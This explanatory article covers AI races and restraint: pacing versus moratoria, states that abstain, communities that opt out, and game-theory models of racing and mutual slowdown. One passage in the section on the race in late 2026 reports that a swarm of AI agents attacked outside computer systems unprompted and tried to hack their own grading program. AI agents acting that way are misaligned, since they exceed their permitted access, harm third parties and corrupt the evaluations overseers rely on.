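# Slowing down or opting out of an AI race: restraint, protected communities and the costs of falling behind

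## What it means to slow down, abstain or opt out

An AI race is a competition in which each developer or state speeds up its work on artificial intelligence partly because it fears a rival will get ahead. Many people would prefer a slower race, or no part in one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field) until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. People who share that view may run a leading company, govern a country that has never built advanced AI, or live in a community that wants nothing to do with it. Their position affects both what they can do and what they need from others.

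A frontier competitor, meaning a company or state that builds the most capable AI systems of its time, needs its rivals to slow down too if it does. It gives up part of its lead by slowing down, and this adds little safety if a rival builds the same systems a few months later. It can bargain with its rivals by offering to stay slow for as long as they do.

A state that never enters the race has no such offer to make. Staying out doesn't slow anyone else down, and rivals have little reason to reward it. Its problem is that other states grow stronger, so it needs guarantees that they won't use their AI to coerce it or cut it off.

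A community that refuses AI usually lives under laws that other people wrote, among neighbors who have adopted it. It needs the majority to let it farm, teach its children and deal with a bank or a public office without AI. A treaty between Washington and Beijing might give the leading companies all the reciprocity they want and still do little for a village whose county office answers questions only through a chatbot.

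### The terms

Researchers disagree about when competition becomes a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set a strict test. An actor is racing if it makes decisions about frontier AI, the most capable AI at a given time, mainly in order to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before others do. AGI is AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every kind of cognitive work. By that test they saw no race in 2025, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, talent still moved between laboratories and countries, and many leading models were free for anyone to download. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judged that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, although the idea of a race with China has taken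 hold in the United States.

The looser definition, in which fear of a rival need only be part of the motive, fits the competition among companies well and the competition between the two governments at least in part. The choice of definition matters because a government that wrongly believes its rival is racing may start the race it fears, which is one of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's main warnings. Their opponents fear that AI could confer a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate every rival, which would make coming second look intolerable.

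Pacing means advancing AI capabilities no faster than the means of making them safe, without stopping. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses the word in roughly this sense in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where training continues but companies take the time to safeguard their models and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. A moratorium is a halt to a defined kind of AI development, either for a set time or until some condition is met. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month halt to training the largest models. In a 2025 statement, it called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and until the public strongly supports it.

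People who agree about the danger disagree about whether to pause AI development or pace it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. A moratorium does have the advantage that any forbidden project plainly breaks it, whereas pacing leaves room to argue about how fast is too fast.

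Abstention is a state's or company's choice not to develop frontier AI, whether or not it uses AI that others make. A country that lacks the money, chips or engineers to build frontier AI has not abstained, though it may face many of the same problems as a country that has. Opting out is a person's or community's refusal to use AI or adapt their lives to it. A protected community is a group whose way of life is shielded by law, custom or treaty from pressure to match more competitive outsiders. The Amish of North America, who decide together which technologies to admit, are the familiar example. Opting out does not bring protection, so an office worker who refuses to use AI can lose their job for it.

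### Building AI, using it and escaping its effects

"Staying out of AI" can mean more than one thing, as a simple model shows. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) imagine two countries, exactly one of which will develop AGI first. The winner receives a benefit, A. The other receives a benefit, B, from adopting its rival's AGI. If either country hurried at the expense of safety, both suffer a harm, c, which stands for disasters such as an uncontrolled system, new weapons of mass destruction or a war between great powers.

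A state that refuses to build AI gives up its chance of A, but it can still have B if the builders are willing to sell. If it also refuses to use AI, it gives up B. Either way, it remains exposed to c. The model contains only the two competitors, but the same reasoning applies to bystanders, since an AI system beyond anyone's control would also affect countries that had not raced to build it. Roussel and colleagues make the same assumption in their model, where loss of control is a "public cost" that falls on both the developer and its rival.

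Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive, and whether they are right matters a great deal to an abstaining state. B would be positive if the state got cheap medicine and better software from abroad, but it could be negative if the winner used its lead to dictate terms. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume that states put survival first, which would make being at an adversary's mercy one of the worst outcomes. The guarantees an abstaining state needs are in effect attempts to keep B above zero.

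AI also affects communities that opt out in less dramatic ways. A farmer who never uses AI still sells into a market where other farmers use it, and still pays land prices that their profits help to set. By refusing AI, a community can decide what happens within it, but it has much less control over the prices, laws and dangers that come from outside.

### The race in late 2026

American companies lead in AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top the capabilities index of the research institute Epoch AI, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks the OpenAI model first on a separate test of valuable professional work. Google is close behind. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) described its Gemini models as nearer the frontier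 than at any time since February. It also reported that in cybersecurity, the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, matched the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. In China, Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. AI now does much of the work of developing AI. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models which could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier now wrote most of the code at the big AI developers. In November, METR, which tests models, reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). But none of the six models Hong tried on Epoch's own work met the institute's standard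 for an employee.

This feedback from AI into AI development is one of two reasons Amodei gave in September for wanting a slower pace. He wrote that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer and could outrun developers' ability to understand and control their systems. The other reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to, including those of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. According to Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the heads of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day. But Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, found that other leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Slowing down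 was also hard for the companies that wanted to. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and in Martin's reading each saw itself in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, unwilling to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage.

### Two games that look alike

The prisoner's dilemma comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The basic idea of game theory is equilibrium, often called Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no party gains by changing only its own. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Both going to the first shop is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the second, even though one friend would have preferred the other shop. An equilibrium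 is therefore stable, but it may not be anyone's favorite outcome.

Two imagined states, Northland and Southland, can each build frontier AI. Each must choose once whether to hold back or race, without seeing the other's choice. States that abstain and communities that opt out are not players here, since their choices don't change either rival's payoff. The numbers below, from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, show how good each result is for Northland first and Southland second.

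**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | Southland holds back | Southland races |
|---|---|---|
| **Northland holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Northland races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Southland holds back, Northland gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If Southland races, Northland gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Northland does better by racing in either case, and so does Southland. The only equilibrium is for both to race and get 2, though each would get 3 if both held back. A promise to hold back changes nothing unless breaking it carries a penalty, because each side would want to break it even if it were certain that the other would keep its word.

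Now suppose both governments come to see a race as far more dangerous than they had thought. Mutual restraint is then worth more to them by comparison, say 5 instead of 3, while the rest of the table stays the same.

**Trust dilemma**

| | Southland holds back | Southland races |
|---|---|---|
| **Northland holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **Northland races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Northland should still race if Southland races, but if Southland holds back, Northland now does better by holding back too, because it gets a payoff of 5 instead of 4. There are two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing. Both states prefer restraint, but each may race if it doubts that the other will hold back. This is called a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Verification, which means checking that others keep an agreement, can be enough here even without a penalty for cheating, because neither side wants to cheat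 a partner it knows is holding back.

If Northland thinks that Southland will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 5p on average and racing is worth 4p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above two-thirds. With the payoffs that Katzke and Futerman use (10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for mutual racing, 2 for a lone racer and 0 for its victim), the threshold drops to one in nine. The worse a race looks compared with mutual restraint, the less certainty each side needs, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still work. These thresholds depend on the exact payoffs, however, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that in tables like theirs the order of the payoffs is meaningful but their exact size is not.

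Writers disagree about which game the real rivals are playing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that the familiar argument "if we don't build it, they will" has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, then disputes that argument. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, and finds that each side's best policy is to sabotage the other. Katzke and Futerman argue that the rivals face a trust dilemma, because if superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for, a race for it also risks war and loss of control on a scale that neither state could want. The political scientist Robert Jervis had already used both games to analyze how one state's efforts to protect itself threaten others and provoke them to arm, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) recounts.

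In Abraham and colleagues' model, the game two countries face depends on whether the gain from hurrying exceeds the harm from the danger it creates for both. Let x be the chance that a careful country still gets to AGI first when its rival hurries, A and B the values of finishing first and second, and c the harm from the shared danger. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. If it is smaller, they face what the report calls a coordination game, which has the same two equilibria as the trust dilemma. If A is 20, B is 10 and x is 0.3, hurrying alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, which is worth 2. If the harm is less than 2, a country does better by hurrying whatever its rival does. If the harm is greater, a country gains by hurrying only when its rival hurries too, because the danger is then present anyway and caution only lowers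 its chance of winning.

That result assumes that both governments see the same benefits and risks, which they may not. If only Northland takes the danger seriously, it has the payoffs of the second table, while Southland has those of the first. Southland then races whatever Northland does. Northland knows this and races too, so one unconvinced government is enough to bring both back to 2 each. Some kind of disagreement is likely, since nobody can count AI capabilities the way inspectors count missiles, and Rendall and colleagues expect rival states to reach different conclusions about how AI shifts the balance of power between them.

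## Why rivals rush in a one-off race

The two tables above take their payoffs as given. To explain why a competitor would rush toward a danger it recognizes, we need a model of what it gains and loses by cutting corners. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides such a model, and later work on AI races still starts from it.

### Trading safety for speed

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a randomly assigned capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI. Whatever precautions the other teams took, the AI works as intended with probability s, the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

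A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The larger µ is, the more skill counts compared with risk-taking. If µ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains only one point, which is rarely enough to catch a more capable rival. If µ is 0.5, dropping every precaution outweighs any difference in skill.

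If no team knows how capable it or anyone else is, all n teams choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s, and each team values its own success e more than a rival's, so taking victory from a rival is worth s × e. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, for an expected gain of s × e × ε/µ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

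With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. The added danger doesn't improve either team's chance of winning, which would also be one in two if both were completely safe. But if only one team returned to complete safety, its chance would fall to one in eight.

If enmity in this example falls to 0.5, the risk falls from 50% to zero. If a third team joins and enmity stays at 1, the risk rises to 67%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust between rivals, sharing technology and merging projects.

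### Why more information can raise the risk

Real teams know something about their own strength and often about their rivals' strength. When µ is 2, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

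A team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or ruin a victory it would have had anyway. A team that knows it is weak is unlikely to win by being careful, so it cuts corners, while a strong team has a good chance of winning even if it is careful. The most capable team always wins in this version, so the danger is greatest when every team is weak.

When everyone's capability is public, the leader bases its safety level on its lead over the runner-up instead. The safety level equals that lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy runs a 70% risk of disaster even if both teams are very capable. Close races are more common than races in which everyone is weak, especially when capabilities vary widely. With two bitter enemies and µ = 10, the risk is about 1% if each team knows only its own capability and about 10% if each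 also knows the other's.

The pattern has exceptions. When skill counts for little and enmity is low, openness can be safer than secrecy. With two teams and both µ and e at 0.5, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if they are private. When skill counts for a lot, extra teams can also make a race with private capabilities slightly safer, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

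*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) narrowed the result further. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the best score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, and use "decisiveness" to mean how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. They find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. If luck matters a great deal, a leader with a close rival gains little by cutting corners, so both become more careful.

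Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with weapons programs and the space race. In the 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, apparently hoping that the United States would give up. American planners, who couldn't see the real arsenal and believed they were behind, built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The first Sputnik satellite, by contrast, publicly showed a real but small Soviet lead, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. The researchers chose one case for each combination of secrecy and distance, so the cases illustrate the mechanism but don't test it.

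AI companies fall between the public and private cases. Anyone can measure the models they release, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a 2026 paper on AI races, allows for a lag between what a company has built and what its rivals can see. Decisiveness is harder to judge. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest it rises as builders become surer of how to succeed. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published important results. As the uncertainty shrank, the American government spent heavily on the bomb project.

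In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), labs rush for two reasons. Each wants the prize for arriving early, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Labs that immediately publish every finding, and not just how far they have got, slow to the pace they would have chosen together, because none can get ahead and each bears all the danger its work adds.

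Gan models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs get through it in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly and much of the benefit is lost. Gan takes the 18 months and 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the competition so that the labs race at that speed. The results therefore illustrate how the pressures interact and are not a forecast.

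### When catastrophe outweighs victory

Armstrong and colleagues never let a disaster be worse than losing to a bitter enemy. This rules out the view of many people who want a moratorium, that losing control of AI would be far worse than coming second. Roussel and colleagues remove the limit. Their model has two states and four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard.
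- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of lost control, C, falls on both states. A safe victory is worth 1, so C = 3 means that a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe victory is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, weakens the link between being ahead and winning. It works as the reverse of decisiveness.

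Each state either races, with a safety level of 0.85, or pauses, with a safety level of 1. Winning by racing therefore carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W.

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, two equal rivals that both pause each have an even chance of a safe victory, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning to 82%, and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which exceeds 0.5 as long as C is below about 1.6. In that case, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the only equilibrium is for both to race.

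If the rival races, a state that pauses has an 18% chance of winning and leaves the rival an 82% chance of winning dangerously. Its expected payoff is 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15C, compared with 0.425 − 0.15C if it races too. Pausing is better only when C is above about 8.9. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state does best by copying the other, so mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable. Above 8.9, only mutual pausing is stable.

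The same formulas show what happens when luck matters more or winning matters less:

| Equal rivals | Only racing is stable | Both are stable | Only pausing is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |

Doubling the uncertainty makes restraint easier because corner-cutting buys less. A lone racer's chance of winning is then 68% instead of 82%.

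Roussel and colleagues name four "worlds" after their stable outcomes. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, both race or both pause, depending on what each expects of the other. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, which arises only when one state is ahead, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

Suppose the frontrunner's lead is 0.2, which gives it an 88% chance of winning if both sides behave alike, and let W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 2. The frontrunner does best to pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%, but it would stop if C rose above about 3.6. Equal rivals could both pause at C = 2, so a clear lead doesn't always make restraint easier. In other models, laggards have less reason to gamble. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology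 only if it catches up with the leader.

### What the model calls a moratorium

The moratorium in this model is a slower, perfectly safe race in which both states keep developing superintelligence and one of them still gets it. The two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, even though Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. A state that agrees to a real moratorium gives up the prize for as long as the halt lasts, so the temptation to break the agreement may be greater than the model implies.

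*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a model closer to a real halt. If neither side builds, nothing changes and both get 0. If only one side builds, it is sure to finish first. Mutual restraint is stable when the chance of doom times its harm exceeds the chance of success times the value of winning. At a 10% chance of doom, doom must be more than nine times as bad as winning is good. At the 15% that Roussel and colleagues use, it must be more than about 5.7 times as bad. That is well above their threshold of 1.6, though the post measures gains and losses from the present situation, not from the position of a defeated state.

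A real halt also removes the zone in which pausing is the only stable choice. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses while its rival races may still win, and if it wins safely, everyone avoids the catastrophe. A state that really halts can't win, so its restraint doesn't prevent the catastrophe and it does better to race too. The exception in the post is a race in which the loser's AI could also cause doom. Joining the race would then add to the danger, so restraint could again be best whatever the rival did.

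The 15% risk is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys. These include data from more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. Those opinions concern advanced AI in general and don't measure how much danger racing adds compared with pausing. In the formulas, the risk figure affects both danger and speed, because a state that accepts more risk moves faster. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a racing risk of 5% moves the two thresholds for equal rivals to about 2.9 and 5.2, while a risk of 30% moves them to about 0.6 and 21. A more dangerous race therefore makes mutual restraint possible at a lower C but mutual racing much harder to escape.

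The states also choose only once. Real governments could start by pausing and resume if they caught a rival cheating.

### The dispute over the real game

Katzke and Futerman derive their trust dilemma from the racers' main assumption, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. That assumption is itself in doubt. If it held, they argue, a nuclear-armed state that expected an American project to make its deterrent useless would have reason to attack the data centers before the project finished. A system able to overpower every military would also be the worst kind to lose control of, and a sudden leap to that level would leave little time to develop safeguards. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming power over their own country.

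A state racing alone faces all these dangers too, so Katzke and Futerman think it would hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same. But it would also have more time for safety than a state in a close race, and they take no position on how likely a loss of control is. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it builds. It would hold back if inspections made it trust China enough to lower the 20% to less than 10%.

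The model by Abraham and colleagues, which can produce either game, also has no option to stop entirely, since restraint in it means building AGI more carefully. They acknowledge that the second country might do better by learning from the first, or that hasty work might cause early accidents and a public backlash. Either would weaken the reason to rush.

Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, argues that people confuse behavior with incentives. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) describes cities competing to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The cities are racing, but that doesn't mean winning is good for them. This matters because developers use the race to justify imposing risks on other people and to dismiss attempts at coordination, and both excuses require speed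 to be in the racer's interest.

Grace made a similar case in TIME in 2023, comparing AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person sprints because someone else might sprint less carefully, though the ice may break under them all. Grace also points out that researchers and investors may care a great deal which company wins, while it hardly matters to most people. Racing can therefore be rational for those who do it and still be bad for everyone else.

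*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma from the assumption that states care about relative strength. In its model, each state's security equals its own AI capability minus some fraction or multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure, so both race. But the formula has no term for catastrophe, so it can't show whether fear of one would restrain them. Root also begins with a prisoner's dilemma, but finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

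The best argument for racing is that rivals can't trust each other to keep a treaty. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that governments alarmed enough to sign a safety treaty would also see that falling months behind might mean staying behind forever. Either side could break out of the treaty quickly, he argued, and each would fear that the other was about to. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him alongside a 2026 statement by Hunter Ash, who compares AI with nuclear weapons. A country can hold a nuclear arsenal in reserve to deter an attack, but if superintelligence takes effect as soon as someone builds it, a country that has held back has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

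American officials made the same case more bluntly in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" and suggested that winning would help deal with the risks (ChinaTechNews, *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). David Sacks estimates that America leads by only six to nine months (Moriarty, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026). Even Amodei, who wants a slower pace, would slow down only as much as possible without letting China catch up (The News International, *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?*, 2026).

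In reply to Ash, the post argues that a 50% chance of doom is necessary only if doom is no worse than winning is good. The cost of losing also doesn't affect whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, according to the post, because a state that trusts its rival completely compares winning only with the present situation.

This answers Ash's figure but not the whole argument, because a state that isn't sure its rival will hold back has to consider losing. Suppose, in the post's model, that the chance of doom is 10% and doom is 18 times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back when it is at least 50% sure that its rival will. If losing is five times as bad, it has to be at least 75% sure.

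Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders are coming to see losing control of AI as more harmful. They point to the 2023 letter calling for a pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit that year, and the government safety institutes that followed. These are evidence of concern, but they don't show how a leader would weigh a catastrophe against defeat. Bessent's remark suggests that he sees defeat as very harmful, and Rendall and colleagues warn that officials who find second place unacceptable could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

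## When restraint sustains itself over time

In the models so far, each rival chooses once, but real companies and governments can watch each other and change course. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and study why such an agreement is hard to get. In a later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they work out when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. They think both models might also apply to the United States and China.

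### A race that firms can slow and resume

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold marks how capable AI can be before it becomes dangerous, and this threshold rises at a constant speed, g, between 0 and 1. If the more capable firm exceeds the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Disaster arrives at a hazard rate, λ, that either stays constant or rises as that firm moves further above the threshold.

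A firm with capability A whose rival has capability A′ earns a profit flow of exp(αA − βA′). Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Each discounts future profits at rate r. In this model, pacing means that both firms advance at the threshold speed g and run no risk.

Suppose the firms are level at the threshold and the hazard above it is constant. If both pace instead of racing, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β), because its own progress slows but so does its rival's. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up (1 − g)α. The paper's main theorem compares the hazard with these two amounts to determine whether each sacrifice is worthwhile. When the hazard varies, Fudenberg and Koh use the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make a race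 from the threshold worth the same to the firms.

| Effective hazard | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

The theorem covers strategies that depend only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold. Below 0.5, both firms earn more when both race than when both pace, so they aren't in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.5 and 1, they face a trust dilemma, so racing is still the best reply to a rival that always races.

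Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. One firm is at the threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind. If both race, the leader's future profits are worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.3448 per unit of its current profit flow. The leader could instead pace until its rival draws level, which takes 0.2 units of time, and then race. It would collect 0.1504 during the safe period. The race that follows is again worth 0.3448, but discounting reduces that to 0.1892. The total is 0.3396, slightly less than the leader would get by racing from the start, because it gives up its whole lead for a short period of safety.

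The same slowdown benefits the leader if the rival also starts pacing once it catches up. Pacing together is worth 0.4 from then on, which brings the leader's total to 0.37. With an effective hazard above 1, the leader gains by slowing for a while even if the rival never slows.

Restraint also has to start early. AI systems that exceed the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, so a long wait for safety research to catch up is risky. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two firms that are level in the race do better by waiting only if the wait is shorter than about 0.12 units of time. If they race at full speed for another 0.12 units, they get so far ahead of the threshold that they earn more by racing on.

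### The threat to start racing again

Firms can also base their choices on their rival's past behavior. Under a grim trigger rule, both firms pace until either departs from pacing, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this rule can sustain permanent pacing from a level start at the threshold whenever both firms earn at least as much from pacing as from racing. When each firm sees the other's progress immediately, they can sustain any permanent pacing that both prefer to a race.

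The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. This partly answers Aschenbrenner's worry about a quick breakout, since a rival that sees one can respond just as quickly. But under this rule a single departure, even a wrongly suspected one, ends restraint for good. Both firms would then have a reason to forgive each other, and a firm that expects forgiveness has less to fear from cheating. A state that has never built frontier AI cannot use this threat, so it depends on the builders continuing to find restraint worthwhile.

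*Racing to Ruin* helps show how much the ability to resume matters. In its model, stopping is permanent because rebuilding teams and infrastructure would cost too much, and the danger disappears once both firms have stopped. With the same profit formula and a constant hazard greater than α, a firm left alone in the race prefers to stop. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops, the other will too, and if both see stops immediately, the race ends at once.

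If the hazard is between α − β and α, both firms would gain by stopping together, but neither stops, because each would carry on even if its rival had left the race for good. In the corresponding range of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can keep to a slower pace because each can speed up again. An irrevocable promise to stop therefore works well against a severe danger, but against a moderate one it removes a firm's only means of holding its rival to the bargain.

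When the hazard grows with capability, firms that observe each other perfectly always stop eventually, though competition can lead them to a higher capability before they do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the firms share a prize. If they always split it evenly, they stop at a capability of about 1.0, where the hazard is 0.3. If the more advanced firm takes a larger share, they can reach about 3.5, where the hazard is 0.8.

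### How soon a rival must find out

Companies finish models before they release them, so a rival may learn of a breakout late. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between building a model and deploying it, and assume that only deployed capability earns profits, creates danger and is visible. A firm can then race in secret for L units of time and build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds.

With a constant hazard of 0.9, a discount rate of 3 and the other values as before, pacing is worth P(0) = 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4. A cheat's profits grow at α − βg = 1.5 while its rival is still pacing. Subtracting that from the discount rate plus the hazard (3.9) leaves a net rate of 2.4. After discovery both firms race, profits grow at only 1, and the net rate is 2.9. The value of cheating is therefore

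B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(−2.4L)/2.9

Setting B(L) equal to 0.4 gives e^(−2.4L) = 0.232, so L = −ln(0.232)/2.4, or about 0.61. If cheating takes longer than that to discover, the firms' trust dilemma turns back into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by cheating and pacing collapses, even though both would still prefer pacing to a race.

These units of time aren't years, because a discount rate of 3 a year would mean that a firm valued profits a year away at only 5% of profits today. The risk of disaster is a better guide to how long they are. At this hazard rate, racing for 0.61 units would have about a 42% chance of causing a disaster.

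The same calculation gives these limits for other hazards:

| Constant hazard | Longest delay that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any delay |

Firms that see only a moderate danger need to discover cheating almost immediately, while firms that see a severe one can tolerate long delays. Pacing at a hazard of 1 or more doesn't rely on punishment, so it survives any delay. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium whatever the delay, so even when faster discovery makes restraint possible, the firms must still come to expect it of each other. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

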